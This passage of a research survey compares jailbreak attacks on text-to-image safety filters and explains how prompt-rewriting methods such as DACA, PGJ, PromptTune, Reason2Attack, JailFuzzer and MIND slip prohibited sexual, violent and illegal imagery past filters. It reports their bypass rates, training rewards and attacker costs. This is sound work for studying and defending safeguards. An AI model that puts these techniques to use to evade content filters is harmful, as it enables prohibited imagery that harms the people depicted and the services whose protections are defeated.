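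| Reason2Attack | The prohibited prompt | A chain of reasoning and a rewritten prompt | Worked examples, then rewards | ASR, with a vision-language model as judge |

Deng and Chen give "success rates", and Huang and colleagues give an "attack success rate". This report calls both bypass rates because they measure how often prompts pass the filters.

### Why an ordinary sentence can pass

Fluent rewriting works because of the filter-generator discrepancy that Li and colleagues describe. The filter has to detect the user's intent, while the generator only has to render the objects, colours and positions in the description. Many texts can describe nearly the same picture, and a filter flags only some of them as requests for prohibited content. Deng and Chen attribute the attacks to this gap, which they call an incomplete alignment between the text and image spaces.

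Suppose a provider banned pictures of snow. The filter would reject the word and its close synonyms. A description of a field under a layer of cotton wool has nothing to do with weather, yet the picture might look like a snowy field. Huang and colleagues write the principle as two conditions on a sensitive expression $\delta$ and its replacement $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Sim}\big(\mathcal P(\delta),\mathcal P(\theta)\big)\approx 1,\qquad \mathrm{Sim}\big(\mathcal S(\delta),\mathcal S(\theta)\big)\ll 1.$$

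$\mathcal P$ stands for how a thing looks to a person and $\mathcal S$ for what the words mean. The replacement should therefore look almost the same as the original but mean something quite different. Li and colleagues set similar conditions for their search-based attack and estimate both with scores from public models. PGJ instead relies on what a language model has learned about how things look, and no step in the attack measures whether the two conditions hold.

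DACA exploits the fact that a scene's meaning depends on how its parts combine. A filter may allow each part on its own, while the generator puts them all in one image. In one example, Deng and Chen gave DALL·E 3 a description sentence by sentence, and the image gradually became more similar to the original request. This fits the explanation, although a single example is weak evidence.

The same reasoning suggests that fluent rewriting should fail against a good output filter and work best when the prohibited quality is visible. A wound is recognisable by its appearance, but theft differs from ordinary taking in who owns the object, which a picture may not show. Several of Huang and colleagues' examples, under headings such as illegal activity and discrimination, replace a word for a wrongful act with a word for an innocent one, so it is hard to say what in the picture is still prohibited.

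### Fixed instructions: DACA and PGJ

The survey by Liu and colleagues classifies both attacks as black-box prompt engineering. Both also meet the stricter zero-query condition.

DACA uses a language model in three separate steps. The model extracts the visual components of the prohibited scene, replaces any sensitive component with a more neutral description, and then assembles the results into coherent sentences. Deng and Chen first tried doing all of this in one step, but this worked less well for complicated scenes.

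The test of the attack used 100 prohibited prompts in five categories. Six language models rewrote each prompt several times, which produced 3,600 attack prompts for DALL·E 3. The average bypass rate ranged from 46.8% with Qwen-14B, a relatively small model, to 76.6% with Qwen-Max. With GPT-4, it was 74.8%. Erotic prompts had the lowest rate with every model, between 23% and 45%. On Midjourney, a commercial image service, the rate was 64%, but this figure covers only 25 prompts with four images each.

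Deng and Chen then resubmitted 180 of the DALL·E 3 prompts ten times each, and between 78% and 98% of the attempts passed, depending on the language model used for the attack. They had chosen these prompts for the quality of their first-round images, so these higher pass rates measure how reliably a good prompt works again, not how well a new prompt will do. In SneakyPrompt's results, by contrast, an unchanged prompt always passed a text-only filter again. Deng and Chen attribute the variation in their own results to the language model in the filter, which may assess the same text differently each time.

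Deng and Chen used CLIP similarity to assess the content of the DACA images, and no classifier or person judged whether the images were prohibited. For reference, they generated images from 100 harmless prompts and found an average similarity of 0.274 between prompt and image. The images from the resubmitted attack prompts scored close to that, or higher, against the original prohibited requests. Those from the first round scored lower, and part of the difference must come from the selection. Gory and erotic requests lost more of their content than requests for violence, crime or discrimination. Deng and Chen attribute this to breaking the scene down too coarsely to capture small details.

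PGJ makes smaller changes. A language model identifies the sensitive expressions in a prompt and proposes replacements. Writing the instruction for this still took some skill. GPT-4 responded to the team's first version with words spelled like the originals, and the resulting image was harmless. The attack worked after the team explained what kind of similarity the replacements needed.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 prohibited prompts in five categories and sent the altered versions to six generators. On DALL·E 3, the bypass rate ranged from 60.5% for pornographic prompts to 98% for illegal activity. The rate also varied moderately with the choice of language model. Averaged over the categories, it was 77% on DALL·E 3 with GPT-3.5, 84% with GPT-4o and 90% with Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen.

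In a smaller comparison with 100 prompts, PGJ had an average pass rate of 91.5% across the six generators. On SDXL, the only open model of the six, PGJ and all four competing attacks passed every time, including Ring-A-Bell, which uses strings of meaningless tokens. SDXL therefore probably had no prompt filter, which would inflate PGJ's average. To measure content, the team compared the images with the original requests and found similar scores for most attacks, but it did not count how many images were prohibited.

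The team also asked GPT-4o to judge whether prompts were harmful. It missed 12.2% of the original prompts and 43.8% of the altered versions, so it still flagged over half of the altered ones. A text filter that handles meaning well can evidently close part of the gap between the words and the picture.

### PromptTune: learning from pairs

Jiang and colleagues began with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The model rewrites a prohibited prompt once, and the untuned variant of the attack consists only of this step.

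To train the model, the team drew 66,000 prompts from three collections, had the model rewrite each one twice, and gave both versions to the guarded generator, SDXL-Turbo. Each rewrite's score was the CLIP similarity between the resulting image and the original request, or zero if the prompt was blocked. A score above 0.26 counted as a success. If at least one of the two rewrites succeeded, the higher-scoring one became the preferred example and the other the rejected one. If neither did, the team discarded the pair.

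One tuned variant simply imitates the preferred rewrites. The other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method that also makes use of the rejected ones. For an original prompt $p$ with preferred rewrite $p_l$ and rejected rewrite $p_r$, DPO reduces the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(p_l\mid p)}{\pi_0(p_l\mid p)}-\log\frac{\pi(p_r\mid p)}{\pi_0(p_r\mid p)}\right]\right).$$

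Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a rewrite, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these experiments, sets the scale. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the preferred rewrite ten times as likely and doesn't change the probability of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.58. Making the rejected rewrite less likely also reduces the loss.

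The tests used three sets of 100 prompts, all focused on pornographic content. The table gives the results for one set, from the image-sharing site Civitai. The first three rows show bypass rates. MACE and SafeGen alter the generator and don't block anything, so their rows show the average CLIP similarity between the images and the original requests.

| Safeguard | No attack | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | PromptTune, untuned | PromptTune, imitation | PromptTune, DPO |
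|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 9% | 6% | 27% | 70% | 67% | 97% |
| Text classifier | 15% | 0% | 5% | 29% | 17% | 70% |
| Image classifier | 53% | 30% | 64% | 75% | 64% | 77% |
| MACE | 0.214 | 0.186 | 0.210 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| SafeGen | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.206 | 0.236 | 0.242 | 0.243 |

The fair comparison for the untuned variant is with Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, since none of the three queries the target. Against the keyword filter, the untuned variant raised the bypass rate from 0.09 to 0.70, while MMA-Diffusion reached 0.27. The untuned variant also had the highest bypass rate of the three against the other two filters. Both search-based attacks did worse against the text classifier than the unaltered prompts. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the unreadable text the attacks produce.

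With MACE, a concept-erasure method, images from the untuned variant matched the original requests less well than images from the unaltered prompts did. The same happened with the other two prompt sets. This is probably because MACE, unlike a keyword filter, weakens the generator's ability to depict the subject, so a milder description only moves the image further from the request.

The image classifier's row needs some caution because more than half of the original prompts passed it without any attack. A rewrite can also pass an image filter just by producing a tamer picture. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues used the FID score, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically. They compared each attack's images with those an unguarded generator made from the original prompts. The untuned variant usually scored closer to the unguarded images than the two search-based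 attacks did, but FID is unreliable for small sets, and each of these contained at most 100 images.

### Reason2Attack: examples, then rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose ethical restrictions had already been removed, in two stages.

The first stage teaches the model how to reason about a rewrite. It draws on frame semantics, the linguistic theory that a word's meaning depends on the wider context it evokes. A term that seems unrelated to a sensitive subject may suggest it in the right setting. The team used a database of links between concepts to find such terms, and a language model to explain the connection and write candidate prompts. They tried these prompts on the generator, kept those that worked and had GPT-4o write out the steps leading to each. This produced 400 worked examples, 100 each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal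 content. The team then trained the model to continue the text of these examples, as in ordinary language-model training.

So far the model has seen what successful reasoning looks like but has received no feedback on its own attempts. The second stage provides this through reinforcement learning on 2,490 further prompts. For each one, the model writes eight versions, and each version earns the reward

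$$r=0.2\,R_{\text{length}}+0.8\,R_{\text{pass}}+R_{\text{image}}.$$

$R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 if the prompt has fewer than 77 tokens, and $R_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if it gets past the safeguards. $R_{\text{image}}$ is 1 if the CLIP similarity between image and request exceeds 0.26, and otherwise equals the similarity. An answer without written reasoning gets no reward. The length term addresses a problem that hurt DACA in tests by Huang and colleagues, where its prompts exceeded the input limits of two generators.

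The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether the model becomes more or less likely to write such a prompt.

| Attempt | Short enough | Passes | Similarity | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No image | 0 | −1.06 |
| B | Yes | No | No image | 0.20 | −0.81 |
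| C | Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 1.20 | +0.43 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 2.00 | +1.43 |

If only complete success earned a reward, A, B and C would all score the same, and the model would learn nothing from a group without a D. With partial rewards, it also learns that C was better than B. TCBS focuses more on near misses for a similar reason, but it has to repeat its search for every prompt, while Reason2Attack stores what it learns in the model.

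The main test used 400 new prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text filter and an image filter. The attack could try up to six rewrites of each prompt, with four images per rewrite. It succeeded if at least one image passed the filters and was classified as prohibited by the judge, a vision-language model called InternVL2-8B. The ASR was 90%, with an average of 2.5 rewrites per prompt. It was lowest for sexual content, at 83%, and highest for disturbing content, at 96%. With only one rewrite per prompt, the overall ASR was about 60%.

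The judge, InternVL2-8B, is the weakest part of this evidence. Zhang and colleagues chose it because an existing classifier for unsafe images recognised little except sexual content. They tested it on images generated from prohibited prompts with no filters in place, and it flagged between 83% and 100% of the prompts in each category. But the test included no harmless images, so it didn't measure how often the judge flags them by mistake. Such mistakes matter when one flagged image is enough for a request to count as a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images and its errors were independent, a request that produced 24 harmless images would count as a success 71% of the time.

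Zhang and colleagues also sent the finished prompts to two commercial services, without further training.

| Service and content | Original prompts | Reason2Attack |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, sexual | 1% | 61% |
| DALL·E 3, violent | 16% | 74% |
| Midjourney, sexual | 27% | 55% |
| Midjourney, violent | 72% | 73% |

Rewriting the prompts greatly increases the success rate on DALL·E 3. On Midjourney, violent prompts succeeded almost as often without rewriting, so the attack accounts for little of the 73% success rate.

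### The case for fluent rewriting

The proponents' best argument is that LLM-based attacks suit the people who might attack a deployed service. Such an attacker probably has no gradients, no copy of the model and no knowledge of the filters, but can write ordinary sentences or ask a language model for them. Tests with strings of meaningless tokens may therefore be a poor measure of the risk from this attacker. Zhang and colleagues argue that people without a background in AI find it difficult to construct effective nonsense words, so attacks that depend on them have limited use outside research.

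In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts by hand, without optimisation or access to the model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their best strategy had an average ASR-4 of 71.50%, against 86.56% for the strongest automated attack in their comparison. Anyone who could write a description could therefore achieve most of that attack's success rate on this older model. The result also means that a language model mainly adds speed and volume. Deng and Chen put the cost of a DACA prompt at about 3.5 US cents with GPT-4, and PGJ took 5.5 seconds per prompt in tests by Huang and colleagues.

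Readable prompts are also harder to filter out. Huang and colleagues report average perplexities of 36 for DACA and 185 for PGJ, compared with 882 for SneakyPrompt, 6,474 for MMA-Diffusion and nearly 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell. They suspect that DACA's very long prompts distort its figure, but the gap between the two families is too wide for that to explain it. A filter that rejects improbable text would easily catch MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, but would have to reject many innocent prompts to catch PGJ. Huang and colleagues point out that banning the replacement words would also block harmless requests that use them.

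A readable prompt is also easier for developers to learn from, because they can see which description the filter misjudged and collect similar cases for training. They can't do this with a token string that happens to have the right embedding.

The claim about expertise needs qualifying because an attacker may not be able to use just any chatbot, and the second grade of attack requires the ability to train a model. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to run their attack and left out GPT-4 and Qwen 3, because safety mechanisms limit how those models handle sensitive content. Zhang and colleagues used a model without such restrictions.

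### What a rewriter cannot see

A language model that never receives the target's response writes prompts without feedback on which words pass the filter or how the generator renders a euphemism. An attacker can compensate by trying many versions, but then loses much of the advantage over a search.

Later attack papers make this complaint too. *GenBreak* (2025), which trains another prompt-writing model, observes that some earlier attacks produce very harmful images with prompts that filters easily catch, while others get past the filters but produce nothing really harmful. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that not every prompt from its language models works, and adds a procedure that picks promising candidates to save queries. PGJ had an ASR of only 13% when Zhang and colleagues tested it with one prompt per request against two filters and their own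 judge. In the same tests, an attack that steers a language model towards cultural references reached 69%, but needed about 22 queries on average.

Proponents of LLM-based attacks reply that training supplies the missing signal. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who removed parts of their training procedure and repeated the test. The averages count a request that failed all six times as six queries.

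| Training | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 4.5 |
| Worked examples only | 74% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only for complete success | 74% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, partial rewards | 87% | 2.6 |
| Worked examples, then partial rewards | 90% | 2.5 |

Training nearly doubled the success rate and reduced the number of queries. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with partial rewards, and adding the worked examples contributed only three more points. Feedback from the generator and its filters helped most, and the objection is that a rewriter lacks this feedback.

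PromptTune's results are similar, except that training a model to imitate successful rewrites did not reliably help. Against the text classifier, imitation lowered the bypass rate on the Civitai prompts from 29% to 17%, while DPO, which contrasts better rewrites with worse ones, raised it to 70%. A model apparently needs to learn what fails as well as what works. More attempts also helped. Against the same classifier, the DPO variant's bypass rate on a set of short prompts rose from 71% with one try per request to 98% with ten, although another table in the paper gives 83% for what appears to be the same single-try test.

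It is less certain that training also preserves the prohibited content. Jiang and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. As they raised it, the bypass rate against the text classifier rose from 51% to 71% and then 92% on one prompt set. The FID score worsened from 183 to 207 and then 235, meaning the images moved further from what the original prompts would have produced. The other two prompt sets followed the same pattern. Small samples make each FID value doubtful, but the agreement across all three sets suggests a real trade-off between bypassing the classifier and preserving the content. Against MACE, even the DPO variant improved on the unaltered prompts by only 0.002 to 0.011 in CLIP similarity, so the training did little to recover a concept that the generator had largely lost.

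The tuned variants of PromptTune got their training signal from a guarded generator's responses to tens of thousands of rewrites. They need no queries for a new prompt, which is what Jiang and colleagues mean by a query-free attack, but they are strictly zero-query only if the training used a surrogate. GenBreak trains against a substitute generator, so its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real target, as it does for a search run on a substitute. This dependence is not always severe, since Reason2Attack's prompts carried over from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to DALL·E 3.

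*JANUS* (2026) adds the objection that good results typically require training models with tens of billions of parameters, at considerable cost. PromptTune and Reason2Attack, however, used smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Reason2Attack also trained only a small set of added parameters, which reduces the computing power required.

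## Attacks that combine the two, and whether the division still holds

Reason2Attack fits both families' definitions because it uses reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes its prompts. Other attacks combine the two more explicitly. In a combined attack, a search or learning procedure selects among prompts or strategies that a language model usually proposes.

Some developers of recent attacks instead distinguish attacks by the feedback each attempt provides. *JANUS* criticises earlier searches for optimising a stand-in, such as similarity to a chosen text, rather than the real aim of producing a prohibited picture that passes the filters. Wen and colleagues criticise attacks whose only feedback is whether a query succeeded. If these criticisms are right, the source of a prompt matters less than the information used to decide which prompts to keep.

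### Feedback through examples

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early combined attack. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to imitate examples in its input without any change to its parameters. The model receives an instruction and four example prompts, then writes a similar prompt. The image generator produces a picture from the new prompt, and two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, score it. FLIRT learns only by updating its list of examples. If either classifier labels the picture unsafe, the new prompt may replace one of the examples, and the model imitates the updated set in the next round.

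The team tried several rules for updating the list. The scoring rule replaces the lowest-scoring example whenever a new prompt scores higher. A more cautious rule changes only the most recently added example, so the rest of the list stays close to the original handwritten prompts.

The team compared FLIRT with an earlier method that uses the classifiers' scores only once. The earlier method generates 1,000 prompts, picks mostly high-scoring ones as examples and then generates 1,000 more. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33.6% of its images were unsafe, compared with 85.2% for FLIRT with the scoring rule and 69.7% for the cautious version. The cautious version is the fairest comparison because about 97% of its prompts were unique, as with the earlier method, against 57% under the scoring rule. Repeated feedback therefore roughly doubled the success rate without reducing variety. However, the same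 classifiers were used to guide the attack and measure its success, so part of the gain may come from prompts that exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

A success rate can be misleading when an attack repeats prompts. Against a generator with the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the scoring rule succeeded 90.8% of the time, but only 30.8% of its prompts were unique, so in 1,000 attempts it could have found at most about 308 different prompts that worked. A rule that always replaced the latest example succeeded only 49.8% of the time, but 96.8% of its prompts were unique, so it must have found at least 466 different prompts that worked. The second rule would teach a developer more about the gaps in a safeguard.

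### A memory and an imitation filter

JailFuzzer, the attack in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, is structured like a fuzz tester, a software-testing tool that feeds a program many altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. In JailFuzzer, two agents do this work, each a language model with a memory and a few tools.

The first agent, which can read images as well as text, checks whether the target blocked the latest prompt and writes several variants. The second agent ranks the variants, and only the top one goes to the target. To rank them, the second agent imitates the filter, using earlier prompts that passed and others that failed as examples. If the latest prompt passed but its image strayed from the request, the second agent ranks the variants by meaning instead. The search ends when the image reaches a CLIP similarity of 0.26 with the original request.

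JailFuzzer keeps its models' parameters fixed but builds up a memory that carries over from one request to the next. It allows each request four attempts in the first round and sets the failures aside. After collecting successes on other requests, it retries the failures in up to five more rounds, with up to ten attempts in each. SneakyPrompt instead starts afresh with every prompt.

In a test with 200 prompts, JailFuzzer had a bypass rate of 88.30% against a text classifier on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of those successes may have depended on what it learned from other prompts in the test, so an attacker with a single request might succeed less often.

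### Working out the defences

In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, the attack, called MIND, tries to learn from the way an attempt fails. It sorts the target's responses into five outcomes:

- A written refusal points to a prompt filter.
- A black or blurred image points to an output filter.
- A harmless version of the requested scene suggests that the generator has softened the content.
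- A prohibited image that doesn't match the request has passed the safeguards but missed the target.
- A prohibited image that matches the request is a success.

Each outcome has its own reward, so the search can prefer one failure to another. MIND also keeps a running estimate of the target's defences. The estimate covers the balance between text and image filtering, the overall strictness, the risk that new wording will change the meaning, and the probability that each concept will trigger a block. After a written refusal or a softened image, a language model names the concept $c$ that probably caused it, with a confidence $p$. The program then updates the estimate $G_c$ for that concept:

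$$G_c\leftarrow G_c+\eta\,(1-G_c)\,p.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $G_c=0.2$, $\eta=0.5$ and $p=0.8$, one failure raises the estimate to 0.52 and a second raises it to about 0.71. Yang and colleagues describe this as an approximate Bayesian update, a way of revising probabilities using evidence, but the formula can only raise the estimate. If the language model wrongly attributes a failure to a concept, a true Bayesian update would lower the estimate when a later prompt containing that concept passes, but this formula doesn't correct the error.

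The program turns the estimate into written guidance for a language model, which produces the next group of prompts, and keeps those with the highest rewards. MIND stores successful prompts with the estimate at the time so that it can reuse them against similar defences. The method assumes that different safeguards fail in visibly different ways. If a service gave the same response to every block, the program would have to guess which filter was responsible.

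Wen and colleagues' attack, CRACK, divides a similar task among three agents. A Defense Agent suggests which safeguard is blocking the prompt and why, an Attack Agent revises the prompt, and a Judge Agent combines their conflicting assessments into one score. The agents repeat this over several rounds, in what the team calls a debate. Reinforcement learning uses the score and the target's actual response to improve the choice of strategy for the next revision. CRACK therefore learns which general approach to try, while a language model writes the prompts. RunawayEvil also learns to choose among strategies, but it attacks video generators.

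Wen and colleagues compare nine attacks and credit only CRACK with identifying which safeguard caused a block. Their comparison omits MIND, which appeared two months earlier and attempts the same thing. CRACK also cannot observe the target's filters, so its Defense Agent makes an informed guess, and only the target's verdict can reveal whether that guess was wrong.

### Searches without a language model as writer

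Two recent searches also improve on the older feedback, but without a language model to write the prompts. The attack in *JANUS* uses two probability distributions over tokens. One, $N_t$, stays close to the prohibited request, and the other, $N_c$, stays close to a version without its explicit words. The attack draws prompts from a mixture of the two:

$$p_\alpha=\alpha N_t+(1-\alpha)N_c.$$

The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the more of the prompts resemble the original request rather than the cleaned version. The program adjusts $\alpha$ through reinforcement learning. The reward is mainly a classifier's score for how harmful the image is, which counts only if the prompt and image pass the filters. JANUS fits its two distributions in advance and learns only $\alpha$ from the target, whereas Reason2Attack trains part of a language model.

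The paper tests how much each part contributes on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, counting a prompt as successful if any of its eight images is. The full attack had a success rate of 44.50%. Replacing the harmfulness score with a fixed reward lowered the rate to 32.33%, and using one distribution instead of two lowered it to 26.87%. In this test, the source of the candidates mattered at least as much as the detail in the feedback, which counts against the view that feedback alone is decisive.

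No fixed value of $\alpha$ did as well as the trained attack. Training can only arrive at a value between 0 and 1, which a tester could also set by hand, so the advantage presumably comes from using different values for different requests, or from good prompts that the program finds while $\alpha$ is still changing.

FGD-Jail, by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to evaluate prompts. An evolutionary search combines changes from a stock prepared in advance, and the attack's two surrogate filters, a conventional classifier and a language model, each estimate the risk of rejection. The search uses whichever risk is higher:

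$$R=\max(R_{\text{classifier}},\,R_{\text{LLM}}).$$

Suppose the two filters give one candidate risks of 0.1 and 0.7, and another 0.4 and 0.4. Their average risks are equal, but the second has the lower maximum, so ranking by maximum risk selects the candidate that doesn't depend on a weakness in only one filter.

The rest of the score depends on whether the risk is above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Fit}=\begin{cases}S_G-\lambda R-\Omega & \text{if } R>\tau,\\ S_G-\Omega & \text{if } R\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

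$S_G$ is the CLIP similarity between the original and altered texts, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the risk, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for damage to the wording or structure. Once the estimated risk is low enough, reducing it further doesn't improve the objective. The search then focuses on preserving the meaning, so it doesn't sacrifice content to reduce the risk more than may be necessary.

### A search that starts from a rewrite

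Jiang and colleagues tested whether the two families complement each other. They used PromptTune's DPO variant to rewrite each prohibited prompt, then gave the result to SneakyPrompt as its starting point. The table shows bypass rates against the text classifier for three sets of 100 prompts. The fifth column, calculated from the two attacks' separate rates, gives the share of prompts that at least one attack would get past the classifier if the two failed independently.

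| Prompt set | SneakyPrompt | PromptTune | Combined | Expected from separate attempts | Average queries, SneakyPrompt | Average queries, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56k | 51% | 71% | 96% | 86% | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Civitai | 46% | 70% | 96% | 84% | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| ShortPrompt | 88% | 83% | 98% | 98% | 10.5 | 2.3 |

On the first two sets, the combination did better than expected from separate attempts, which suggests that a rewrite can fail and still give the search a better place to start. On the short prompts, the combination only matched the expected rate. PromptTune reached 98% on that set without any search by trying ten rewrites per request, so the search may have done little there except reduce the number of queries.

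SneakyPrompt already passed the keyword and image filters at least 97% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. Against the altered generators, MACE and SafeGen, starting from a rewrite raised the CLIP similarity with the original request by 0.007 to 0.018. It also lowered the average number of queries in 14 of the 15 combinations of safeguard and prompt set. The exception was SafeGen with short prompts, where the average rose from 3.6 to 4.2.

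These counts exclude the 132,000 rewrites that the team submitted to the guarded generator to train PromptTune. Against the text classifier, the combination saved between two and eight queries per prompt, so an attacker who trained on the real target would need to attack at least 16,000 further prompts before the queries saved matched those used in training.

The combined attack had a mixed effect on image quality. The FID score, on which lower is better, worsened in eight of the 15 cases and improved in seven, and Jiang and colleagues describe the quality as comparable. The score improved on all three sets against the text classifier, the filter SneakyPrompt had the most trouble passing. It worsened every time against the keyword and image filters, in one case from 128 to 222. Where SneakyPrompt could already pass the filter, starting from a rewritten prompt seems mostly to have moved the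 images away from the request.

### Rival classifications

The attack papers classify earlier work in several ways. The table shows where six of them place three well-known attacks. A dash means the classification does not include the attack.

| Source | Basis of the classification | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Procedure or tool | Search-based | – | LLM-driven |
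| *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* | How much text the attack replaces | Token-level | Prompt-level | Prompt-level |
| Yang and colleagues | Main technique | Black-box search | Semantic manipulation | Semantic manipulation |
| Wen and colleagues | Access | Black-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Li and colleagues | Access | Query-based | – | Transfer-based |
| Jiang and colleagues | Access | Black-box | No-box | – |

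Ring-A-Bell changes class most often. It counts as prompt-level because it replaces the whole text, and as semantic manipulation because it targets a concept. That puts it beside DACA in two rows of the table, but the same filter probably would not stop both, since DACA writes readable descriptions and Ring-A-Bell produces strings of meaningless tokens.

Researchers disagree more sharply over how to classify attacks by access. Wen and colleagues call Ring-A-Bell white-box because it uses a model's internal representations. Jiang and colleagues call it no-box because it never queries the target, and *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* discusses it among the black-box attacks. The public text encoder that Ring-A-Bell uses is also part of some versions of Stable Diffusion. When one of those versions is the target, the encoder is both a surrogate and part of the target, so the label depends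 on which description a researcher chooses.

Zhang and colleagues follow an earlier survey in dividing attacks into pseudoword-based and LLM-based. A pseudoword is a token string that has no ordinary meaning but still affects the picture. The first class is defined by a property of the text and the second by the tool that produces it, so some attacks fall outside both. For example, the version of SneakyPrompt limited to common English words uses neither pseudowords nor a language model.

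Some classifications group attacks from opposite families together. Li and colleagues group FLIRT with SneakyPrompt because both refine prompts using the target's responses. Yang and colleagues classify FLIRT and JailFuzzer as black-box search, but in their experiments they list SneakyPrompt as optimisation-based and JailFuzzer as agent-based.

*JANUS* separates attacks that refine one prompt from attacks that train a generator of prompts, and places both SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer in the second class. SneakyPrompt fits there because it trains a small neural network to propose tokens, but JailFuzzer fits less well because it changes only its memory.

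### Two axes

Much of the disagreement disappears if a classification records separately what proposes the prompt and what feedback selects it.

| Feedback that selects the prompt | A program changes words or tokens | An off-the-shelf language model writes | A language model trained for the attack writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | DACA, PGJ, PromptTune (untuned) | – |
| Scores from public models, or the target's internal signals | MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell, Jailbreaking Prompt Attack, Prompting4Debugging, U3-Attack, FGD-Jail | – | GenBreak |
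| The target's verdicts, and scores of its images | SneakyPrompt, DiffZOO, TCBS, HTS-Attack, JANUS | FLIRT, the metaphor-based attack | PromptTune (tuned), Reason2Attack |
| The target's responses, after a language model interprets them | – | JailFuzzer, MIND, CRACK, RunawayEvil | – |

The trained models in the last column received their feedback during training. The table omits handwritten prompts, which have a person as the proposer.

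The division between search-based and LLM-based attacks follows the columns, while classifications by access mostly follow the rows. Two of the experiments above come close to varying one axis at a time. FLIRT and the earlier method both had a language model write from examples, but FLIRT used the classifiers' scores repeatedly, and its success rate was twice as high at the same level of variety. In the test of SneakyPrompt, a language model supplied the starting text while the search and its feedback stayed the same, and the bypass rate on two prompt sets rose from about 50% to 96%. Both axes matter, so replacing the old division with one based only on feedback would lose information.

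The columns still help predict whether a prompt will read fluently, and so whether a perplexity check is likely to catch it. They are much less informative about whether a prompt will pass a text filter in general. *JANUS* compares several attacks on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with a text classifier as the prompt filter. PGJ, which uses a language model, had a bypass rate of 32.75%. Among the three attacks that change tokens, the rate was 7.65% for MMA-Diffusion, 34.00% for SneakyPrompt and 94.25% for JANUS itself. The JANUS figure deserves some caution because it comes from the attack's own developers, but even without it, SneakyPrompt is much closer to PGJ than to MMA-Diffusion.

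## What each family needs from the attacker

Researchers disagree about which family is the more practical threat, partly because they consider different burdens on the attacker. Li and colleagues object to attacks that query the target repeatedly, because queries cost money and the provider can monitor them. Jiang and colleagues also object to the work that some searches require on a surrogate model for every new prompt.

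For an outsider with little equipment, the least demanding automated attack is to have a language model rewrite the request once. But LLM-based attacks that train or coordinate several models can need more queries, hardware and skill than a search does.

| What the attacker needs | Search-based | LLM-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Jiang and colleagues: a public text encoder for Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, the target's responses for SneakyPrompt | Li and colleagues: no access to the target for DACA or PGJ | Wen and colleagues: the target's verdicts and images for CRACK |
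| Queries to the target, per prompt | Jiang and colleagues: none for Ring-A-Bell or MMA-Diffusion, an average of 2 to 18 for SneakyPrompt | Jiang and colleagues: none for untuned PromptTune | *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*: an average of 2 to 15 for JailFuzzer |
| Computation, per prompt | Jiang and colleagues: 15 minutes for Ring-A-Bell, 22 for MMA-Diffusion | Jiang and colleagues: under 4 seconds for untuned PromptTune | Wen and colleagues: about 2 minutes for CRACK |
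| Skill | Li and colleagues: enough to run published code for SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion | Li and colleagues: enough to run published code for DACA and PGJ | *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*: enough to build agents from language models |
| Exposure to monitoring | Li and colleagues: repeated queries for SneakyPrompt | Li and colleagues: no trial queries for DACA or PGJ | *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*: a risk of losing access through wasted queries |

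### Queries to the target and steps on a surrogate

A query is a request to the generator under attack. The attacker may have to pay for it, the provider may log it, and a filter may block it. A step on a surrogate model can run on the attacker's own computer, where it uses only time and electricity. Some papers call both "queries", which makes certain searches look much easier to notice than they are.

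By default, Ring-A-Bell takes 3,000 steps per prompt and MMA-Diffusion takes 1,000, according to Jiang and colleagues, and both use the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a surrogate. On one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, Ring-A-Bell took 912 seconds per prompt, MMA-Diffusion took 1,329, and PromptTune's untuned language model took 3.6. For 100 prompts, that would be about 25 hours, 37 hours and six minutes, respectively. The difference matters mostly to people who need many prompts, including those who test safeguards, because someone who wants a single picture can wait.

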